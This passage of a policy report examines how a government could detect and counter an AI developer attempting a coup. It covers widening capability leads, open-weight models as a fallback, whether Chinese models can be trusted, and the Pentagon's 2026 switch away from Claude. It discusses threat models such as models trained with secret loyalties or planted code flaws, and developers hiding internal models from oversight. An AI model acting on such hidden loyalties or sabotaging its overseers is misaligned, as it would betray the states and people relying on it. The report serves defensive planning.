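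Davidson's (2026) revision in *Updates from METR report* is more useful for judging whether the gap would keep growing. It separates how soon AI will automate research from how much progress will accelerate afterwards. He moved strongly towards an earlier date for automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which he calls "far from inevitable". A modest rise in capability had produced a surprisingly large rise in useful research labour. Progress had also doubled without computing power holding it back, which he thinks rules out the strongest bottleneck views, including some that economists have endorsed. But shortages of computing power could still slow progress later, which he had always thought was the most plausible version of the objection.

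Davidson's point about research labour matters for rivals too. If a modest rise in capability brings much more research labour, a developer only slightly ahead could do research much faster than its nearest rival. That would make a small lead more likely to grow.

### Whether rivals would speed up as well

Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power, including those between companies and states, work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. They accept that the spread of AI could help preserve those checks. Other developers already use AI in their research. OpenAI reports using it in practically all parts of the company, and Google in almost all work that involves writing code. Neither would have to start from nothing if Anthropic's methods worked, though wide use does not prove that either company is making faster progress.

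A three-month lead might give an AI company only a small advantage now. In one scenario modelled by Lifland and colleagues, AI sped up progress to 1.2 times its normal rate in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. A rival three months behind on the same path would have been at about 1.4 times in November. The leader would then have been gaining the equivalent of eight days of normal progress on its rival each month, which a state would hardly notice. The gap could become much larger if the speed-up kept growing, since the rival would always reach each increase three months late.

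How much the rival could copy is harder to say. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that at least some of the methods would work elsewhere if they leaked, and that Anthropic is trying to keep them secret. Lifland and colleagues expect China could probably steal the recipe for training a very advanced AI researcher, but that would not give the American government a counterweight.

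### What a widening lead would look like

To tell whether leads were growing, an observer would need to track both how long rivals take to match a record and how many points they trail the leader by. Rising scores alone would not show this, because every company could be improving faster.

| What is happening | Time a rival takes to match a record | Points between leader and rival |
|---|---|---|
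| All companies speed up at once | Falls | Stay about the same |
| Rivals speed up a few months after the leader | Stays about the same | Increase |
| Rivals never get the speed-up | Increases | Increase |

The acceleration of 2024 looks like the first row. GPT-4's lead of almost a year was worth nearly six points at the pace of progress then. Most later leads were much shorter, but progress had become about twice as fast, so they were still worth four or five points. The acceleration probably came mainly from the method behind reasoning models, which human researchers invented and other companies soon copied. An acceleration that comes from a company's own AI may be harder to copy, since a rival would first need AI that was nearly as good.

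By November 2026, the capability gap between released models showed no clear sign of widening. Anthropic and OpenAI had each matched one of the other's recent records within seven weeks, but these are only two cases.

At 14 points a year, a three-month lead is 3.5 points. If the leader improved twice as fast and rivals still took three months to catch up, the gap would be seven points. Epoch AI's new method can distinguish models about three points apart, so that increase should become visible over several consecutive releases. A single large jump would be weak evidence, because companies release models at different times.

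A developer planning a coup could keep its best models out of these comparisons. A state would then need every leading developer to report internal scores regularly, on a common scale, and outsiders to check them. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies also report how much of their research AI produces, and how they divide spending between human staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. A sudden shift of computing power to those systems might reveal an acceleration in research before any model was released.

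The checks would have to be quick. METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation. At a speed-up factor of 9, a developer would make almost two years of normal progress in that time.

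## Open-weight models as a fallback

A state that learns late that one developer has pulled ahead may not have time to negotiate with another developer. If it had already downloaded an open-weight model and had machines ready to run it, officials could start using the model the same day without negotiating.

### The case for owning a copy

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw a downloaded copy, alter it or watch what people do with it. When export controls took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, downloaded models kept working. A rogue developer might cut off its own customers and also bribe, threaten or hack a rival that was supplying the state. If the state already holds the weights, the rogue developer cannot cut off its access by putting pressure on a supplier.

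Whoever runs a model also sets its rules. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders in the middle of an incident cannot use tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get their accounts flagged. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in saying this, but the point seems right.

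In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the organisation's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argues more generally for owning AI instead of renting it. One of his examples is a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. He thinks a few AI companies are now trying to control access to AI, much as one company once tried to control access to the web. A supplier that turns on its customers is an extreme case of what worries both him and Delangue, though neither was discussing coups.

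*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that some safety research is possible only with access to a model's weights. A state that kept an open-weight model as a fallback could therefore let its auditors study the model's internals for as long as they liked.

Open models also tend to be cheap to run. AISI priced a simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. It cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A state could partly make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it on work that divides into many small pieces, such as checking thousands of programs for flaws.

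### How far behind the best open models are

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from two or three months to ten. Epoch AI calculates the lag from its Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *Leading AI companies* gives a separate figure for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis. An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

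| Who measured it | Period or date | What they compared | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Overall capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| Independent analysis | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Independent analysis | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
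| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Overall capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Overall capability, Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |

Epoch AI's estimate of four months is shorter than the almost seven months implied by its 8-point gap, mostly because of how it dates the lag. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. It recalculates the index many times on resampled test results and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore count as level even if its estimated score is a few points lower. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

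Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how much this choice matters. When it came out on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, about six points below the best closed model, a gap equivalent to roughly five months. The first closed model to pass 151.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had also done so five months earlier. But if Kimi K2.6 counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points more, the lag falls to two and a half months, because OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models than GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 February.

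Faster progress at the frontier in early 2026 probably explains the rest. Converting points to months is imprecise anyway, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also 8 points apart and came out eight and a half months apart. Six months is the safer figure for choosing a fallback, because a model that hasn't been shown to be worse may still be worse.

More worryingly, Epoch AI also notes that open models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Some of the private gap may be an artefact, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. Still, developers won't have trained their models on a benchmark for resisting a coup, so the lag of eight to ten months on private tests may be the better guide.

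Raschka measures an open model's lag from the first day a public closed model scored at least as high, with no allowance for near-ties. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Release-day figures therefore show the lag at its smallest.

In cybersecurity, open models have lagged closed ones by about half a year. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which requires long planning, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. According to a 2026 joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China, an American developer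 had found by September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old.

Open models were further behind on some other tasks. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating of professional work, which means it would win about 63% of comparisons. Officials piecing together a conspiracy from a company's emails would need to find several facts scattered through a very long text. On a test of that skill, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

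The lag may also be longest when a state most needs a fallback. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that the lag moves in cycles. A leading lab jumps ahead by discovering a new way to improve models, then others work out the method and catch up. Open models took about eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, and under five to match the model that began the next cycle. The shorter lag helps a state that has a fallback, but a rogue developer would be most tempted to act just after a jump, before anyone had copied the new method.

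These figures exclude the three to four months that a leader may keep a new model to itself. With that delay added, Kimi K3.1 Pro was six or seven months behind the leader's internal model in early December, and Ergo was nine or ten months behind.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows

Hugging Face's use of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026 is the one real test of an open model as an emergency fallback. The company's disclosure confirms press reports that hosted models had blocked its analysis of an attack because their filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It also corrects Forlini's report that the company had used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. Hugging Face credits its existing AI-assisted monitoring with the detection and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards.

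That analysis reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the analysis didn't send any of those credentials outside the company. This would matter even more to a state, because its logs might contain military secrets and the company hosting its AI might be under suspicion.

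GLM-5.2 was almost certainly weaker than the OpenAI models it was investigating. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the best open model for cyber work when Z.ai released it in June, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. So a weaker model was able to work out afterwards what stronger ones had done, which is encouraging for officials who need evidence before they can act.

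GLM-5.2 read logs that did not change as it worked, and nobody was trying to mislead it. An investigation of a rogue developer might go worse, because leaders who expected it could delete records or plant false ones.

The companies whose filters blocked Hugging Face had no quarrel with it, so a state that relied on a friendly rival's hosted model could be blocked too. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the companies. A government could probably arrange an exemption from the filters, but it would have to do so before the emergency.

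Most ministries would find an open model harder to run than Hugging Face did. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached real use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The cost of computing was an obstacle for 27% of respondents and the difficulty of deployment for 23%, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Delangue has said that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. A government department is probably more like the hospital than like Hugging Face.

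### Whether a state could trust a Chinese model

If the US government had wanted the strongest open-weight model in December 2026, it would have had to use a Chinese one. Amazon's Ergo was almost three months further behind. Less than two weeks before Amazon released Ergo's weights, the House committees concluded that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance that customers wanted.

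The committees also warned that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss. Running a model on an isolated network stops it from sending secrets abroad, but it could still give slanted advice or write code with a deliberate security flaw.

In one respect, this danger is smaller for a counterweight than for everyday use, because a flaw planted for Beijing would not serve the leaders of an American company. A Chinese model could therefore still be a useful second opinion on that company's AI. But China's government might see an advantage in a long American constitutional crisis, so a state would be unwise to let a Chinese model make decisions that no other model or person checks.

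Chinese models also depend more on American ones than they appear to. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling American models on a huge scale since 2024. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy.

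If the agencies are right, the lag is short partly because American companies sell access to their best models, and Chinese companies would probably fall further behind a rogue developer that kept its model internal. They could still learn from its rivals' models, so their lag behind the rest of the frontier might not grow. Training on the suspect model's answers might conceivably also pass on some of its hidden dispositions.

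### Whether the chips and the supply would last

The largest open models need a lot of hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. If each parameter takes one byte, GLM-5.2's weights alone need ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Kimi K3's need 35. Smaller models are less capable. Mozilla found that the best model that fit on a single server scored ten points below the top score on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fit on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

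One or a few servers might be enough for a security team using an open-weight model to read logs, but matching a rogue developer's research would depend more on the government's computing power than on its access to the weights.

The supply of new models could also end. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source but also stressed security and control. Observers have predicted a crackdown since January 2025, but open releases have continued.

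Money is another reason to doubt that the releases will continue. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing could probably end the releases by withdrawing its support.

An export ban would not affect existing copies, but they would become outdated. A model three months behind the frontier on the day of the ban would be fifteen months behind a year later, unless the state could improve it. The older model might still be good enough for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as finding known kinds of software flaw.

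### What a rogue developer could do with the same models

Anyone can download an open model, including the people the state is trying to stop. A rogue developer would gain little capability from one, since it already has a better model. But it might use a Chinese open model in an attack to hide its involvement. Hugging Face could not tell at first whether its attackers were using a hosted model or an open one.

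If the developer knew which open model an agency relied on, it could also test attacks on an exact copy until it found some that the agency's model missed. Agencies could make this harder by retraining their copies in secret and using several different models, which a large government could manage more easily than a small one.

Other attackers would have the same tools. AISI points out that once a developer publishes dangerous weights, nobody can recall them or monitor their use. The House committees say removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. They cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Officials busy with many such attacks would be slower to notice an unusual one from a company they trusted.

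### The American debate over restrictions

In 2025 the Trump administration considered several ways of discouraging the use of Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), these included trade restrictions on the developers and an order making American companies that hosted the models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these ideas, but the release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived them.

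David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, objected that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, those labs or their allies proposed banning open models. Companies routinely lobby against competitors, so such proposals are not a sign of a plot. But a ban would help a rogue developer by removing a source of AI that the developer could not switch off.

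On 27 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Google and twenty other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, though the Council on Foreign Relations quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company "has never advocated for a ban". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open models while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology. The administration's voluntary testing framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

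Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not restricted any Chinese developer over distillation, but expected limits on what agencies may buy. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported a plan to make companies reveal which Chinese models they use. The House committees recommended building an American alternative and tracking where Chinese models are running.

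A rule that kept Chinese models out of every government system would take away the strongest fallback unless it exempted isolated, vetted copies. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes testing all models, Chinese or not, for dangerous capabilities before companies can sell them. A government could use the same tests to choose its fallback model if they also covered hidden flaws.

Promoting American open models would ease the problem of trust but not remove it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote such models. If most of them came from one or two companies, one of those companies might be the rogue developer. A reserve that included models from several countries would be safer against that risk, even if some of the models were weaker.

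## How quickly a government can move to a rival developer

A rival frontier developer would usually have a stronger model than any open-weight one, but before a state could use it, officials would have to agree terms with the developer, check the model's security and connect it to the agencies that need it. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from the US Department of Defense, which spent much of 2026 replacing Anthropic's Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

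Anthropic refused contract terms, but it was not a rogue developer. It argued its position openly, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude. The case therefore shows how fast a government changed suppliers when the old one was willing to help, which a rogue developer would not be.

### Four contracts, one model on the classified networks

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. But only Anthropic seems to have been supplying frontier AI on the Pentagon's classified networks at the time. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic met the requirements for classified work in late 2024, and Claude was the only large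 language model publicly known to be running on those networks until early 2026.

Anthropic had needed a long time to get that far. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records, among the facts both sides accepted, that a Pentagon agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. In June officials approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data.

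Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". His reason, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), was that the one supplier might have fallen behind the frontier. Using more than one supplier is also the remedy for a supplier that turns on the state, though Michael wasn't thinking of that risk.

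### How the two sides fell out

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a portal that gives more than three million staff access to AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He and the Pentagon's Emil Michael began exchanging draft contract language on 4 December, so the Pentagon had about twelve weeks' warning that it might lose its main supplier.

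On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

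Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). But the military could not replace Claude immediately. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to transfer its services to another provider. Within days, Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026) relayed reports that US forces were still using Claude in the Iran war.

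Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon announced the decision on 5 March, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Amodei responded that soldiers must not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that he had been discussing a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon.

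### How long the replacement took

OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk, the Pentagon began formal tests of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to see which ones 25 of its heaviest users preferred. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the tests continued through the spring.

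The most important system to move was the Maven Smart System, a platform owned by the data company Palantir that the military uses to choose targets. Claude was deeply integrated into it. On 10 September Michael told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", which suggests early July at the latest. In early June, Tech Times still described the choice of replacement as unsettled. The move therefore probably took between 100 and 135 days, though neither end is firm.

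Michael also said that about 90% of classified work had moved by then and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Hegseth's six-month deadline had passed two weeks earlier.

Adding models to the unclassified portal took even longer, even though the Pentagon had no dispute with the companies involved. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both joined on 31 August 2026, with approval for sensitive unclassified data only.

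| What the government did | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Got a rival to agree to supply classified networks | From 27 February 2026 | Hours |
| Began formal tests of rival models | From 27 February 2026 | 3 days |
| Moved Maven to rival models | 27 February to June or early July 2026 | About 100–135 days |
| Moved about 90% of classified work | 27 February to 10 September 2026 | 195 days |
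| Planned to finish moving classified work | 27 February to 30 September 2026 | 215 days |
| Put ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil after signing contracts with their makers | 14 July 2025 to 31 August 2026 | 413 days |

Tests of rival models began three days after the ban, and the models took roughly 100 to 130 days to get from testing to approved use in Maven. Claude stayed in use on some classified systems for at least 195 days after the president told agencies to stop using it immediately.

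On 26 October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. They thought it was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but the two reports they cite for this are from March and so don't contradict Michael's later figure. Michael, however, had an interest in describing the move as a success, and moving 90% of the work doesn't show that the new models do it as well as Claude did. He did say that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

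### What takes the time

Installing a different model takes minutes, according to Scientific American, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping models is simple. Four other things seem to cause most of the delay.

The first is security approval, because any replacement has to pass strict reviews before it can run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that software changes on such systems can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

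A government approves a new model much faster when it has already approved the supplier's service. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July 2026. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by 4 August agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT that already had federal security authorisation. That took at most 26 days, whereas the Pentagon had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic as a new supplier.

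Integration is slower because the model is only one part of a larger system. Staff have to disconnect each use of the old model separately. Defence contractors had also built Claude into their own products, so the Pentagon depended on them to find and replace it. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded Maven's development but the military only licenses the platform from Palantir. They want the government to regain control of the systems that hold its data. That should make it easier to change models later, even if the government keeps buying them.

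Kahn describes the military's Claude as more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, and says it isn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Replacing an AI that ran operations by itself would presumably take longer, so the 2026 figures may be too optimistic for a military that relies more heavily on AI.

People also have to relearn their work. Someone who has used one model for months knows which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones, and that those who built the most elaborate routines around Claude will have the most trouble. An opponent who knew about the switch could try to exploit it while staff are still adjusting.

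Contracts took the least time at first, but their terms did not stay settled. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hastily added limits on surveillance after protests from its staff and the public. Changing a model's behavior takes longer than changing a contract, and Pentagon documents suggest that the department also wanted a model that would rarely refuse a military request, according to *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026).

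Even an approved model may be much less useful inside the government than outside it. In September an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email. Someone investigating a rogue developer through such a portal would have a frontier model, but would be using it by pasting documents into a chat window.

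### What the courts allowed

Anthropic's lawsuits challenged the penalties. Neither court questioned that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier, so the lawsuits probably did little to slow the switch.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and each led to a separate case. In one, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first issued a *Preliminary Injunction Order* that stopped agencies from enforcing the February ban while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also ruled that the government should have let the company respond before punishing it, and had shown no urgency to justify skipping that step.

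The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April it declined to suspend the label. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon, letting it keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. At that point the Pentagon's label was valid under this law but invalid under the first.

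The September ruling would help a government that suspected a developer had gone rogue. The law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the danger that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that the government need not prove a hostile motive, because the question is what a company does. Early in a coup, officials might have good evidence of odd behaviour but almost none of intent, and under this ruling they could still remove the company's products from military systems.

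The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant only deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that the government can now treat openly agreed licence terms as a threat. That concern is unsurprising from a group that represents technology companies, but if the label makes companies warier of military work, the government will have fewer approved suppliers to turn to.

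The two courts also saw the danger differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, took seriously the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as Federal Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military had deployed it. The company could not see how the military used the model, and its two restrictions existed only in the contract.

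This helps explain why the Pentagon could safely keep using Claude for months after the quarrel. It would be less reassuring if the supplier were a rogue developer, because a secret loyalty trained into the model beforehand could operate without a connection to the company.

### Forcing a company to supply its model

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders for national defence first. Hegseth threatened to use it on Anthropic, then banned the company instead. Judge Lin counted this against him, because using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so the dispute doesn't show how quickly it would work on an AI company or how courts would rule on its use.

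Against a rogue developer, the Act would be of limited use, since any model that the company handed over might have a secret loyalty. It seems better suited to a rival that has a good model and is reluctant to get involved. (How reluctant rivals would be is a separate matter.)

The speed would also depend on what the government demanded. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were only in its contracts, so an order lifting them would have required no engineering. An order to install an unreleased model on a classified network, or to retrain one for an investigation, would require the company's engineers, who could work slowly if they were unwilling. The threat alone did not make Anthropic cooperate in February, and the company refused two days after hearing it.

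### Stopping a release is easier than getting the model

In June 2026 the government showed that it could stop companies from releasing frontier models. Early that month, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which officials could vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Soon afterwards the Commerce Department prohibited foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them.

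On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to about 20 customers it had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI released the model to everyone 13 days later.

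The arrangement continued after these cases. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that both companies needed government approval for the partners that received their strongest cybersecurity models. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

So the US government could control a model's release within days, at least when companies obeyed. But a ban on release would have little effect on a rogue developer that was keeping its best model internal anyway. The company's staff could also keep using the model unless the order covered internal use.

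The government's own access to the strongest models was much patchier. In June agencies wanted to use Mythos, but the White House had given them no clear guidance on whether they could, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). By late August officials were discussing several sensitive uses of Mythos with Anthropic while another part of the government was defending the ban on the company in court. Agencies couldn't readily use Anthropic's models, even though the government had enough power over the company to take them away from the public.

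A government could combine these two kinds of power. If officials can choose a model's first 20 customers, they can presumably include several agencies, and a 30-day review would let government testers examine a model before the public had it. Neither would give the government access to a model that the developer never intended to release. Letting a few officials decide is also risky. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing who got the newest models with "No law. No process. No oversight." Officials who wanted to abuse their power could use the same discretion to keep strong AI away from courts and legislators.

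### What an emergency would change

The record supports the optimists on one point. A state with several possible suppliers found willing substitutes almost immediately, and after about half a year it had moved most of its classified work to them. It could not have done this with only one possible supplier.

It supports the pessimists on timing. In the earlier invented example, a rogue developer needs 180 days and officials notice on day 100, which leaves them 80 days. A move as fast as Maven's would be too late, since it would finish between about day 200 and day 235, and the 90% mark would come on day 295. If the state only had to add a new model to a service it had already approved, and this took 26 days as it did with GPT-5.6, the model would be ready in time, on day 126.

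The Pentagon would hurry more in a coup, however. It had given itself six months and had a working model in the meantime, so it had time to let 25 users compare the alternatives for weeks. In an emergency, officials could waive some reviews, skip the comparison and borrow the rival's engineers. They could also start with a few hundred investigators and network defenders rather than the whole department. For a group that small, the delay might be days or weeks, though nobody has tested this. Courts would probably not obstruct the move either, given how the judges in Washington deferred to the military during a conflict and how Judge Lin treated the lack of urgency.

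Other differences would make the move slower. The Pentagon ran Claude alongside its replacements for months, but a government that suspected its model had a secret loyalty would have to switch it off first and work without it until the new one was ready. Officials would also need to check software the old model had written, in case it contained deliberate flaws. The suspected developer would not help with the removal, as Amodei had offered to, and might sabotage it. The decision might also take longer. In February the president and defence secretary agreed with each other and settled the matter in one afternoon, which might not happen if the company had allies in the government.

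Finishing the move would also matter more with a disloyal model than in a contract dispute, where moving 90% of the work is close to success. A disloyal model might need only a few well-chosen positions to do harm, and the systems that are hardest to move may be the ones people rely on most.

The Pentagon is better prepared for a second switch than it was for the first. It now has models from several companies on its networks, so the slowest approvals are done and switching between them could be fairly quick. But barring Anthropic leaves a serious gap in its choice of suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two strongest models in late 2026, and the military was relying more on OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders turned rogue, the Pentagon would first have to readmit Anthropic, which it had just spent seven months removing, to switch to the other top model.

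## Government AI programs and the computing power they would need

A government with its own frontier model would not have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. By late 2026, neither the United States nor any European government had announced a model of its own near the frontier. Announcements about government AI can make such a model sound closer than it is, because they cover four different things: models that public bodies trained, computers they own, company models they host, and institutes that test companies' models. Only the first would free a government from depending on a developer.

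### Models that public bodies have trained

Argonne National Laboratory, one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, has trained a language model for scientists. ALCF's *AuroraGPT*, a case study from the laboratory's computing centre, describes a planned series with between 8 billion and more than 400 billion parameters. The model that ALCF names, AuroraGPT-7B-2T, has about 7 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this one needed about

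$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. California's AI law starts to apply at $10^{26}$, about 1,200 times as many, and the largest company training runs had probably passed that figure by early 2025.

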